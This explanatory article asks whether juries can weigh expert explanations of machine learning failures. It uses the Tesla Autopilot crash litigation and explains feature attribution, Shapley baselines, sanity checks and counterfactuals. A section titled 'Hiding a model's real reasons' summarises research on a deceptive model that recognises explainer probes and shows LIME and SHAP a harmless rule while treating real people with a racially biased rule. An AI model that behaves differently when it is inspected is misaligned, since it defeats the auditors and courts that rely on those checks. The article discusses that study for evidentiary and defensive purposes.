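# Can lay factfinders evaluate causal explanations of machine learning failures?

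## What must a jury decide when a machine learning system fails?

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, approached a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida, while its driver, George McGee, was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car's software detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alert and did not apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

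Those facts appear in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which let the case go to trial. A jury then returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Jurors with no training in machine learning had to decide whether a fault in the product had caused the harm.

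The factfinder is whoever decides the facts of a case. In an American trial of this sort, that is usually a jury, but a judge can also hear a case alone. "Lay factfinder" covers both, because few judges know more about machine learning than a juror does.

### Why one error has several explanations

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a machine learning model gets its rules from examples. Engineers choose a mathematical form with a very large number of adjustable values and feed it examples with known answers, such as road photographs with the cars outlined. After each batch, a training procedure adjusts the values to bring the outputs closer to the answers. The finished model's rules exist only as these values, so nobody can look up a written definition of a parked car after an accident.

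The model is also only one part of the system. It might assign an 80 per cent probability to "stationary vehicle ahead". Other code, some of it written by hand, compares that figure with a threshold, and perhaps checks it against radar and the car's expected path, before triggering the brakes. If the threshold is 90 per cent, the car drives on even though the model detected the obstacle. These numbers are invented, but a similar gap between detecting and acting needed explaining at Key Largo.

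So "why did it err?" can have several true answers at once. Glare or darkness may have degraded the sensor input. The training data may be at fault if it included few cars parked across the end of a road. The design of the wider system matters too, and the two sides disputed whether McGee had turned off automatic emergency braking by pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour. Another possible cause is deployment, meaning where and how the maker lets people use the product. The owner's manual reserved Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers engage it on two-lane county roads like this one.

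The last layer is the human user. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, and he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. This behavior is hard to assign to one layer, because he was misusing the system and Tesla recorded the misuse without significantly restricting him.

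The car's data did not resolve the matter. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact, and the car reported no cause for the shutdown.

A jury has to decide only the claims that the plaintiffs bring, and each claim makes some of these answers matter more than others. The plaintiffs in Florida sued for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. An expert who could explain exactly why the software did not brake would help most with the design claim and hardly at all with whether Tesla's advertising misled drivers.

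### What counts as a cause

Suppose a guest falls ill the day after eating chicken at a friend's house, while a stomach bug is going round the guest's office. The question of general causation is whether undercooked chicken can cause that kind of illness. The question of specific causation is whether this chicken made this guest ill. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. If the guest would have caught the bug and been just as ill without the dinner, the chicken is not a but-for cause.

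In lawsuits over toxic substances, the plaintiff must prove both general and specific causation, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science written for federal judges. The distinction applies quite well to software. Engineers can answer the general question of whether a driver-assistance system can fail to brake for a parked car by testing it repeatedly on a track. Whether that failure caused a particular death is a specific question about an event that nobody can rerun exactly.

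The Florida plaintiffs had trouble with the but-for question. Both sides accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even in a car without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she could not know whether he would have left the phone alone in such a car, and that any opinion would be speculative. Her theory was that Autopilot had made him complacent. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

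A harm can have more than one but-for cause. The parties agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided or softened the collision, but perhaps working brakes would have done so too. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, which excludes causes whose link to the harm is too remote or too hard to foresee.

An account of why a model produced its output is thus only part of what the jury needs. The jury also needs to know whether a sound design would have produced a different output, and whether that output would have prevented the injury. The second question is mostly physics. At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet a second. According to the owner's manual, the collision warning monitors the road up to 525 feet ahead, which is a little under six seconds away at that speed. A car braking hard on dry tarmac needs roughly 160 feet to stop. Whether there was room depends on when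 the software had a detection firm enough to act on, and the jury must again rely on experts to determine that.

### Who decides what

The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the factfinder may hear it. The factfinder then decides its weight, meaning how much it should count. For expert testimony, the judge has a special duty, known as gatekeeping, to keep unreliable opinions from the jury. But a judge may not exclude an expert merely for lacking credibility, as the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained in the Tesla order, because cross-examination and opposing evidence are the normal ways to attack testimony that is "shaky but admissible".

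The same standard of proof applies to two questions. The party offering an expert must first show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. Later, in a civil case, the plaintiff must persuade the factfinder that the claim is more likely than not true. The questions are separate because an expert can use a sound method and still be wrong. The National Academies illustrate this with a case about a burned cabin. A fire investigator concluded that a pilot light had ignited vapours from a freshly oiled deck, and the trial judge excluded the opinion as speculative and at odds with eyewitnesses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed because choosing between versions of events is the factfinder's job.

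Many federal courts wrongly treated whether an expert had adequate data, and how carefully the expert applied a method, as questions of weight for the jury. Federal rulemakers amended the rule on expert testimony in December 2023 to stop this. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the rulemaking committee's reporter, describes the amendment as the product of six years of work. A judge must now settle both questions first. If the judge finds the basis for the testimony sufficient, the jury weighs smaller gaps, such as a study the expert never read.

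A plaintiff with no expert may never reach a jury. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York, Nelson Román, ruled for Tesla without a trial against a driver who said that a frozen touchscreen had made her crash. The court held that claims about complex software and vehicle-control systems need expert testimony to establish a defect, according to Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026). The driver had offered no expert evidence that the screen malfunctioned, that it caused the crash, or "that other factors did not contribute", as the judge is quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Defeats Suit Alleging Frozen Touch Screen Caused Accident* (2026). Most lay factfinders who have to explain a software failure will therefore choose among explanations that experts have offered.

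### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The witness must be qualified, by training or by experience. The party offering the witness must also show the judge that four further things are more likely than not true. The US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces publishes the text with the 2023 changes marked; in plain words the four parts are:

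- (a) The expert's knowledge will help the factfinder understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. Judges also speak of "fit": an opinion can be good science and still have no bearing on the dispute.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data. Two experts failed this part when they blamed a man's cancer on asbestos from his father's work clothes, since neither had any information about how much asbestos the father had met at work.
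- (c) The testimony comes from reliable principles and methods.
- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. The 2023 wording is aimed at experts who claim too much. An appeals court had already faulted a witness for giving a phone's precise location when the technique could place it only within a general area.

For part (c), judges draw on the factors listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): testing, peer review, the known or potential error rate, standards for using the method, and general acceptance. The Supreme Court held in that case that Rule 702 makes the trial judge a gatekeeper. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Before *Daubert*, most courts asked only whether a method was generally accepted in its field, and some states, including New York, still do.

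*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) illustrates each factor with a dispute over software. The appeals court allowed evidence from STRmix, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The court noted that laboratories had tested the program by mixing DNA from several sources and checking whether it included and excluded the right people. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had discussed it. Its error rate was low, as it correctly excluded people who had not contributed DNA 99.1 per cent of the time. A national association of laboratories had issued standards for programs of this type. The FBI and many government laboratories used STRmix, which was evidence of general acceptance.

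No single factor is decisive, and the list is flexible. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Supreme Court extended gatekeeping to engineers and other experts who are not scientists. The expert in that case wanted to explain why a tyre had failed, a task much like explaining why software failed. He had ruled out other causes with a four-part test he devised himself, but discounted signs under that test that the owner had inflated the tyre improperly. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony and said that an expert must bring to court the "same level of intellectual rigor" as in ordinary professional work.

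Error rates have since become more prominent. Brandon Garrett's *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence* (2025) quotes the official note to the 2023 amendment of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, under which a judge weighing forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an estimate of how often the method is wrong.

### AI output as evidence, and evidence about an AI failure

Much of the current legal debate about AI in court concerns AI output offered as evidence, such as a face-recognition match used to show who was at a crime scene, rather than why an AI system failed. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) warns that such output may be unreliable in ways hidden inside the program, and that the witness presenting it may have merely "pressed the button". His committee drafted a new Rule 707, which would apply the four tests of Rule 702 to AI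 output offered without an expert, but in May 2026 it held the draft back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any such rule more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Causal explanations of machine failures arise in the other situation, where the AI system's output, or the lack of one, is what went wrong and the parties are arguing about why. Nobody is relying on the output as true. An expert normally has to make the argument about cause, so Rule 702 already applies and what happens to Rule 707 matters little.

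The situations overlap when an expert explains a model's error by running a second program, as experts often do. The second program's output is then evidence about the first model. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules cover this, because testifying experts must demonstrate the reliability of any AI tools they rely on. He sees a gap in the rules for lay witnesses who repeat what a chatbot told them.

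There are several kinds of explanation. Most are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output; Garrett contrasts them with interpretable models, whose calculations people can follow directly. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and a saliency map shows those scores over an image. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, for example that the car would have braked had the Tahoe been facing the other way. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by its internal components and tests the explanation by intervening on them. Models that produce text can also generate explanations of their own answers. Instead of explaining the single error, an expert may offer validation, which measures how often the system is right on cases with known answers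 under conditions like those in dispute. With every kind except validation, the factfinder has to consider faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what actually produced the output.

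## What does a saliency map show about an error?

In a case like the Florida one, an expert might show the jury a saliency map of a camera frame, with the road markings in red for high scores and the parked Tahoe dark. The expert might then testify that the software had ignored the car. Whether the map supports that testimony depends on how the method calculated the scores.

Researchers have published dozens of feature-attribution methods, many of them based on gradients, occlusion or Shapley values. A hypothetical car illustrates how they differ. It has a radar reading *r* and a camera reading *c*, each measuring from 0 to 1 how strongly that sensor indicates an obstacle. The car's brake score is the larger of the two readings, and it brakes if the score is 0.5 or more. On the night of a crash, *r* was 0.2 and *c* was 0.4, so the score was 0.4 and the car did not brake.

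### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. If the camera reading rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the brake score does too, so the camera's gradient is 1. If the radar reading rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the score stays at 0.40, so the radar's gradient is 0. By this measure, the score depends entirely on the camera. For an image, a computer calculates the gradient for every pixel and displays it as brightness.

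A gradient shows only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of an output that follows the curve 1 − e^(−5x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.99, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat and the gradient is only 0.03. A gradient map would leave this input nearly dark even though it produced the whole output.

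Occlusion covers part of the input and measures how much the output changes. In *COVID CT-Net* (2020), researchers slid a blank square across chest scans and marked a region as possibly infected if covering it made their model miss the disease. In the brake example, setting the radar reading to 0 leaves the score at 0.4, while setting the camera reading to 0 lowers it to 0.2, so occlusion also assigns all the importance to the camera.

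But the camera came closer to detecting the obstacle than the other sensor did. Its occlusion score measures how much it supported braking, so an expert who blamed the camera for the error would be misreading the score. Missed detections generally raise this problem, because occlusion with a blank patch identifies evidence that the model used, whereas the dispute is often about evidence that was in the scene but had too little effect.

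The result of occlusion also depends on the size of the patch and what fills it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) compares occlusion settings on radar images used to detect floods and reports that the scores change with the settings.

### Shapley values and the baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the input features and the winnings are the model's output. A feature cannot simply be missing from a calculation, so something has to stand in for it. The baseline is the set of reference values that does so. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

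$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. The bracket is the change in output when feature *i* switches from its baseline value to its actual value. The fraction in front weights each group so that the result is the average change over every order in which the features could switch.

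Two features have only two possible orders. Suppose the baseline is a clear day, with *r* = 0.9, *c* = 0.8 and a brake score of 0.9.

- If the radar switches first, the score becomes the larger of 0.2 and 0.8, which is a change of −0.1. The camera then switches and the score falls to 0.4, a change of −0.4.
- If the camera switches first, the score is the larger of 0.9 and 0.4, which is still 0.9, so the change is 0. The radar then switches and the score falls to 0.4, a change of −0.5.

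The radar's average is −0.3 and the camera's is −0.2. Their sum, −0.5, equals the gap between the crash-night score and the clear-day score. Researchers call this property completeness.

Now suppose the baseline is an ordinary night, with *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.4. The baseline score is 0.6, which is enough to brake. The camera reading was the same on the crash night, so switching it changes nothing in either order. Switching the radar reading lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4 in both orders, so the whole −0.2 is attributed to the radar.

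Another popular method, Integrated Gradients, is also complete and needs a baseline. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way. With the clear day as the baseline, the radar reading is larger for the first third of the path and the camera reading is larger for the rest. The radar therefore gets a third of its 0.7 fall, or −0.23, and the camera gets two thirds of its 0.4 fall, or −0.27. Shapley values with the same baseline rank the two inputs in the opposite order.

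| Method | Compared with | Radar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a tiny change in each reading | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | each reading set to 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | clear day (0.9, 0.8) | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Shapley values | ordinary night (0.6, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | clear day (0.9, 0.8) | −0.23 | −0.27 |

Every row is computed correctly for the same error. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a similar result, in which the same network and method gave different maps with two baselines, and comments that "Neither picture is wrong". The Shapley rows explain two different facts about the car, that the score was lower than on a clear day and that it was lower than on an ordinary night.

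A neutral baseline is rarely available. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the choice of zeros, averages or medians as the baseline for tabular data can fundamentally change the attribution. For photographs, Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image. An all-zero image is black, and real objects can be black, so a black pixel is a poor stand-in for a missing one.

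SHAP, a widely used family of tools for estimating Shapley values, usually fills in absent features from a background dataset rather than from one reference case. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this dataset can change the explanation of the same prediction. The analyst also has to decide whether to make the filled-in values consistent with the features that are present. Doing so can spread credit between correlated features. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (2022) gives a case in which a feature the model does not use gets as much credit as one it does. Such a result would seriously distort the evidence against a defendant accused of building a system that relied on something improper.

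Game theorists proved that the Shapley value is the only division with certain desirable properties, and experts could cite this proof as a reason to trust it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the idea can be applied to a model in many ways that give very different results, so the uniqueness proof is of little help in practice. They recommend the version with a single explicit baseline, the one used in the brake example.

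Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on a baseline as a defect only when the analyst fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the baseline, the exact output being explained, the random seeds and the known ways the method fails. This is sensible, but disclosure does not remove a deeper mismatch with the law. A claim of defective design compares different designs on the same input, and no choice of baseline turns an attribution into that comparison, because a baseline is only a different input to the same model.

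### Whether the map depends on the model at all

Early users often chose saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests that do not rely on appearance.

In one test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the learned values in trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the learned model should change. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random.

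The other test shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. The two were strikingly similar, which suggests that such a map is close to a sketch of the photograph. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network had been made random, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original.

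Later work has narrowed this result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the task. It used images that contained both a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of an untrained network, and guided backpropagation passed the test. An ordinary photograph often has only one prominent object, so any map may have little else to highlight. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomization.

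Researchers still use the test, now as one diagnostic among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledged published criticism of the test but still applied it, and found that the maps of one method, SplitLRP, barely changed when the last three layers of a network were randomized. A method that fails on a task like the one in dispute is a bad choice for explaining an error. Passing shows only that the map depends in some way on what the model learned.

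### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen different methods disagree about the same prediction. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One was LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results.

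"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares how different explanation methods rank the features behind a model's predictions. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, it compared the eleven most important words according to each method. With most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists. For a model that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in broadly opposite orders. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions of a picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

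The practitioners had no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations that conflicted. About a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one were that its method was inherently better, for example because of its theory or because it was newer, and about a third were that the result matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

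Sarpong and Commey think much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because methods with different baselines and definitions compute different quantities. The brake example supports this view. But the practitioners were still mistaken, because they treated the outputs as rival answers to one question. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are correct either, since two methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can even train a model so that different methods agree about it.

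Attributions can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied one attribution method to different kinds of model that made the same predictions, and the attributions still differed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof of a general limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking method can at once be faithful to each model, stable when developers retrain the model, and complete, meaning that it always puts one feature above the other. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings. They describe a lending model in which income and the ratio of debt to income each rank first in about half of the retrained versions.

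This result concerns rankings across a whole dataset, not the explanation of one decision, and SHAP still computes the right values for each model. In a lawsuit, the result matters most when the version of the model that made the error no longer exists. Radar and camera readings are correlated because both respond to the same obstacles, so an expert who retrains a replica of the car's model may get an explanation that is accurate for the replica but not for the original.

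### The lack of an answer key

No reference answer exists that could settle these disagreements. People can mark where the tumour or the parked car is in an image, but the evidence the model used is internal and may lie elsewhere. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that a map highlighting the object can be unfaithful to the model, and a map highlighting the background can be faithful if the model relied on the background.

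*Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which all seven saliency methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists. That is a strong reason not to use the maps to find disease. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the model, because even a faithful map would score lower if the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

Other tests try to measure faithfulness directly. One deletes the features that a method scored highest, retrains the model without them and checks whether accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reviews earlier work in which several methods performed close to random on this test. It also warns that the results of tests that alter the image without retraining depend on the size of the altered patches and on what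 replaces them. Occlusion has the same weakness.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the actual effect of changing those features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients had some success at identifying which features mattered, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28, but almost none at identifying whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Although internal features are not the same as pixels or sensor readings, an expert explaining an error will usually want to say which way a feature pushed the output.

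### Hiding a model's real reasons

LIME and many versions of SHAP work by running the model on altered inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that these inputs often look quite unlike real data, and that a computer can learn to tell the two apart.

"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a deceptive model that contains a biased rule, such as predicting that a defendant is high-risk if and only if the defendant is African-American, and a harmless rule that uses an irrelevant feature. A detector sends realistic inputs to the biased rule and artificial ones to the harmless rule. Real people would therefore get the biased decision, while LIME and SHAP would mostly test the harmless rule because they rely largely on artificial inputs.

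The team tested this on data about defendants, crime in US communities and German loan applicants. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every test case in the first two datasets, and ranked the harmless substitute first in 91 per cent of the German cases. SHAP was harder to fool. The deception removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84 per cent of cases for the defendants, 100 per cent for the communities and 85 per cent for the loans. The versions built to fool SHAP also matched the original biased rule on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases.

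The attack also needs a fairly accurate detector, and the models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. It assumes that the investigator can only feed in inputs and read outputs, but a plaintiff who obtained the source code might find the detector. Most defendants will not have built anything of this kind, and proposed defences include restricting the altered inputs to realistic ones.

The finding matters even when nobody intends to deceive, because a model may still behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data, and an explanation based on those inputs may have little to do with the crash. Researchers have shown a different weakness in gradient maps by making imperceptible changes to photographs that completely changed the map but barely changed the prediction.

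### What an attribution lets someone infer

Even an honest and stable attribution may not support the conclusion a listener draws from it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the inference people most often want to make, which is how the model's output would respond if a feature changed somewhat. Suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Sensitivity is the user's chance of being right when the output rises, and specificity is the chance of being right when it falls. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, so the two add up to 1.

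Under the theorem, the guaranteed sensitivity and specificity of any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, add up to no more than 1. (Linear means, roughly, that if the features do not interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own.) A user who knows nothing more about the model therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss. The theorem applies when the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest and the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are. One can then change the model far from the actual input until the attribution takes any value, while leaving its behaviour near the input unchanged. As a result, a model whose output rises near the input can have the same score as one whose output falls there.

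Both mistakes described in the theorem occur in the brake example. With the clear-day baseline, the radar gets the larger share of the blame, even though a slightly stronger radar reading on the crash night would have left the score unchanged. With the ordinary-night baseline, the camera gets zero, even though the score does respond to the camera.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, since ordinary training might avoid the worst case the theorem describes. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked by changing the feature and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and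 LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing.

The theorem does not rule out attribution in every setting. When the model is a plain linear formula, every common method recovers its behaviour exactly. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the gradient is reliable by definition. For larger changes, an expert with access to the model can instead alter the input many times and record what the model does. In one of the paper's calculations, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90 per cent of cases in which a model was sensitive to ten particular pixels, with no false alarms, provided its output could not change too abruptly. That many runs would take a modest amount of computing.

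### What attribution does well

Defenders of saliency maps mostly see them as a way to find hypotheses. For example, a map can help reveal a "Clever Hans" model, which gets the right answer for the wrong reason. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. A disease classifier might have learned to recognise a watermark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. It would appear very accurate on that hospital's images, and researchers might not think to test for the watermark until a saliency map highlighted the corner where it appears.

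*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) systematically compared attribution maps from models that flag unusual images with pixel-by-pixel markings of where the anomalies were. Every model examined relied on the wrong evidence in at least some cases. Combining several models reduced the problem and improved the results, so the diagnosis had practical value. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used attribution to find similar flaws in models that learn without labelled examples. Many other systems build on such models.

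Researchers can also test how well a method finds such cues by planting a known shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. After confirming that the trained model uses the shortcut, they check whether the method ranks the planted word near the top. This gives them a known correct answer to compare against, which they normally lack. Sarpong and Commey recommend this test for debugging, though a method that finds one kind of planted cue may miss another.

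Once a saliency map has suggested a cue, an experiment can test whether the model relies on it. If the cue is a watermark on an X-ray, an engineer can erase it, or paste it onto a healthy patient's scan, and run the model again. If the prediction changes with the watermark, the jury can rely on the edited scan and the changed output without having to trust the map. Developers can also retrain the model with a penalty for using the suspect region and see whether the errors go away.

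An expert in a crash case could work in the same way. Maps from thousands of night-time frames might suggest that the software confuses parked cars with reflections on the road, which would bear on general causation. For the particular crash, the expert would need the recorded sensor data and the exact software version, and would have to remove the reflection from the frame and see whether the car then brakes.

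## What does a counterfactual explanation show about an error?

If the car brakes when an expert erases the reflection from the recorded frame, the expert has a counterfactual explanation of the error. Finding one is much like applying the but-for test. But most counterfactual explanations change the machine's input rather than the defendant's conduct, which is what most lawsuits are about.

### Searching for the smallest change

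An expert can use a computer to search for the change to try instead of guessing. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes how to do this for automated decisions about people. An applicant who earns £30,000 might learn that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000, and could then check the income on file, contest the decision or try to earn more. The lender would not have to reveal how its model works.

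The computer looks for the altered input *x*′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the actual input, *x*′ is the altered input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for *x*′, and *y*′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalizes outputs that differ from *y*′, and *d* is the distance between the two inputs. The computer keeps raising λ, the weight of the penalty, until the output is close enough to *y*′. Unlike training, which adjusts a model to fit its data, this search keeps the model fixed and changes the input.

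On the night of the crash in the brake example, the radar reading was 0.2 and the camera reading was 0.4, and the car needed a score of 0.5 to brake. Either raising the camera reading by 0.1 or raising the radar reading by 0.3 would have been enough. The camera change is smaller, so the counterfactual explanation is that the car would have braked if the camera reading had been 0.5.

That answer relies on comparing the two readings directly, which makes little sense for features like income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far its values typically lie from their median in a dataset:

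$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A change then counts as small if the feature often varies by that much. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose that in the carmaker's records, radar readings typically lie 0.3 from their median and camera readings only 0.05. The camera change now has a distance of 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2, and the radar change a distance of 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1. The nearest counterfactual now changes the radar reading, although the car and the crash are the same.

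### Many answers, some of them impossible

Even with a fixed distance measure, the search can end in different places depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result, but they also consider the other results useful, because a person may learn more from several explanations than from the nearest one alone. The brake example has two natural stopping points, one for each sensor, while a photograph has far more.

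A single counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depended, as Wachter and colleagues point out. If changing an applicant's race would have changed the decision, the decision depended on race, but race may still have mattered when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Similarly, an expert who shows that a better camera reading would have made the car brake has not ruled out that the radar also contributed to the failure.

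Some counterfactuals describe inputs that could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race (coded as 0 or 1), their earlier grade average and their law school entrance test score. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. With a plain squared distance, the search returned races of 0.9 and −1.0. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, it returned grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. Scaling by the median absolute deviation (MAD) removed the absurd grades. For example, one student's counterfactual was then an entrance score of 34.0.

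Counterfactual explanations are harder to use with images. The smallest change that alters a classifier's answer is often a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, which no camera would record and no person would notice. An expert could truthfully testify that such a pattern would have made the car brake, but the jury would learn almost nothing more about the crash.

### What the explanation takes for granted

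Wachter and colleagues treat features as independent of one another. They argue that this is reasonable for someone checking a file for mistakes, since one entry can be wrong while the rest are right. The same argument works for some accidents. A miscalibrated camera lowers only the camera reading, so a counterfactual that changes only that reading fits the facts. But heavy rain may lower both readings, and then changing only the camera reading describes conditions that could not have occurred.

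This mismatch between features and events violates one of four easily overlooked assumptions that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) identify in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. An applicant who is told to earn more might take a better-paid job, which would reset her length of employment, and the lender might refuse her again for that reason. Their paper is about credit, but the other three assumptions also have counterparts in a case about a crash.

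One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that the training data alone can put different features on a common scale. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data equate a year in a job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor whose data equate it with $10,000. The two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations, just as the radar and the camera changed places above.

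Counterfactual explanations also assume that a decision can be considered apart from the rest of the person's life. But someone who stays in a job to improve a credit score may miss out on a better employer's health insurance. Similarly, a setting that would have prevented one car crash also affects how the car drives on every other road.

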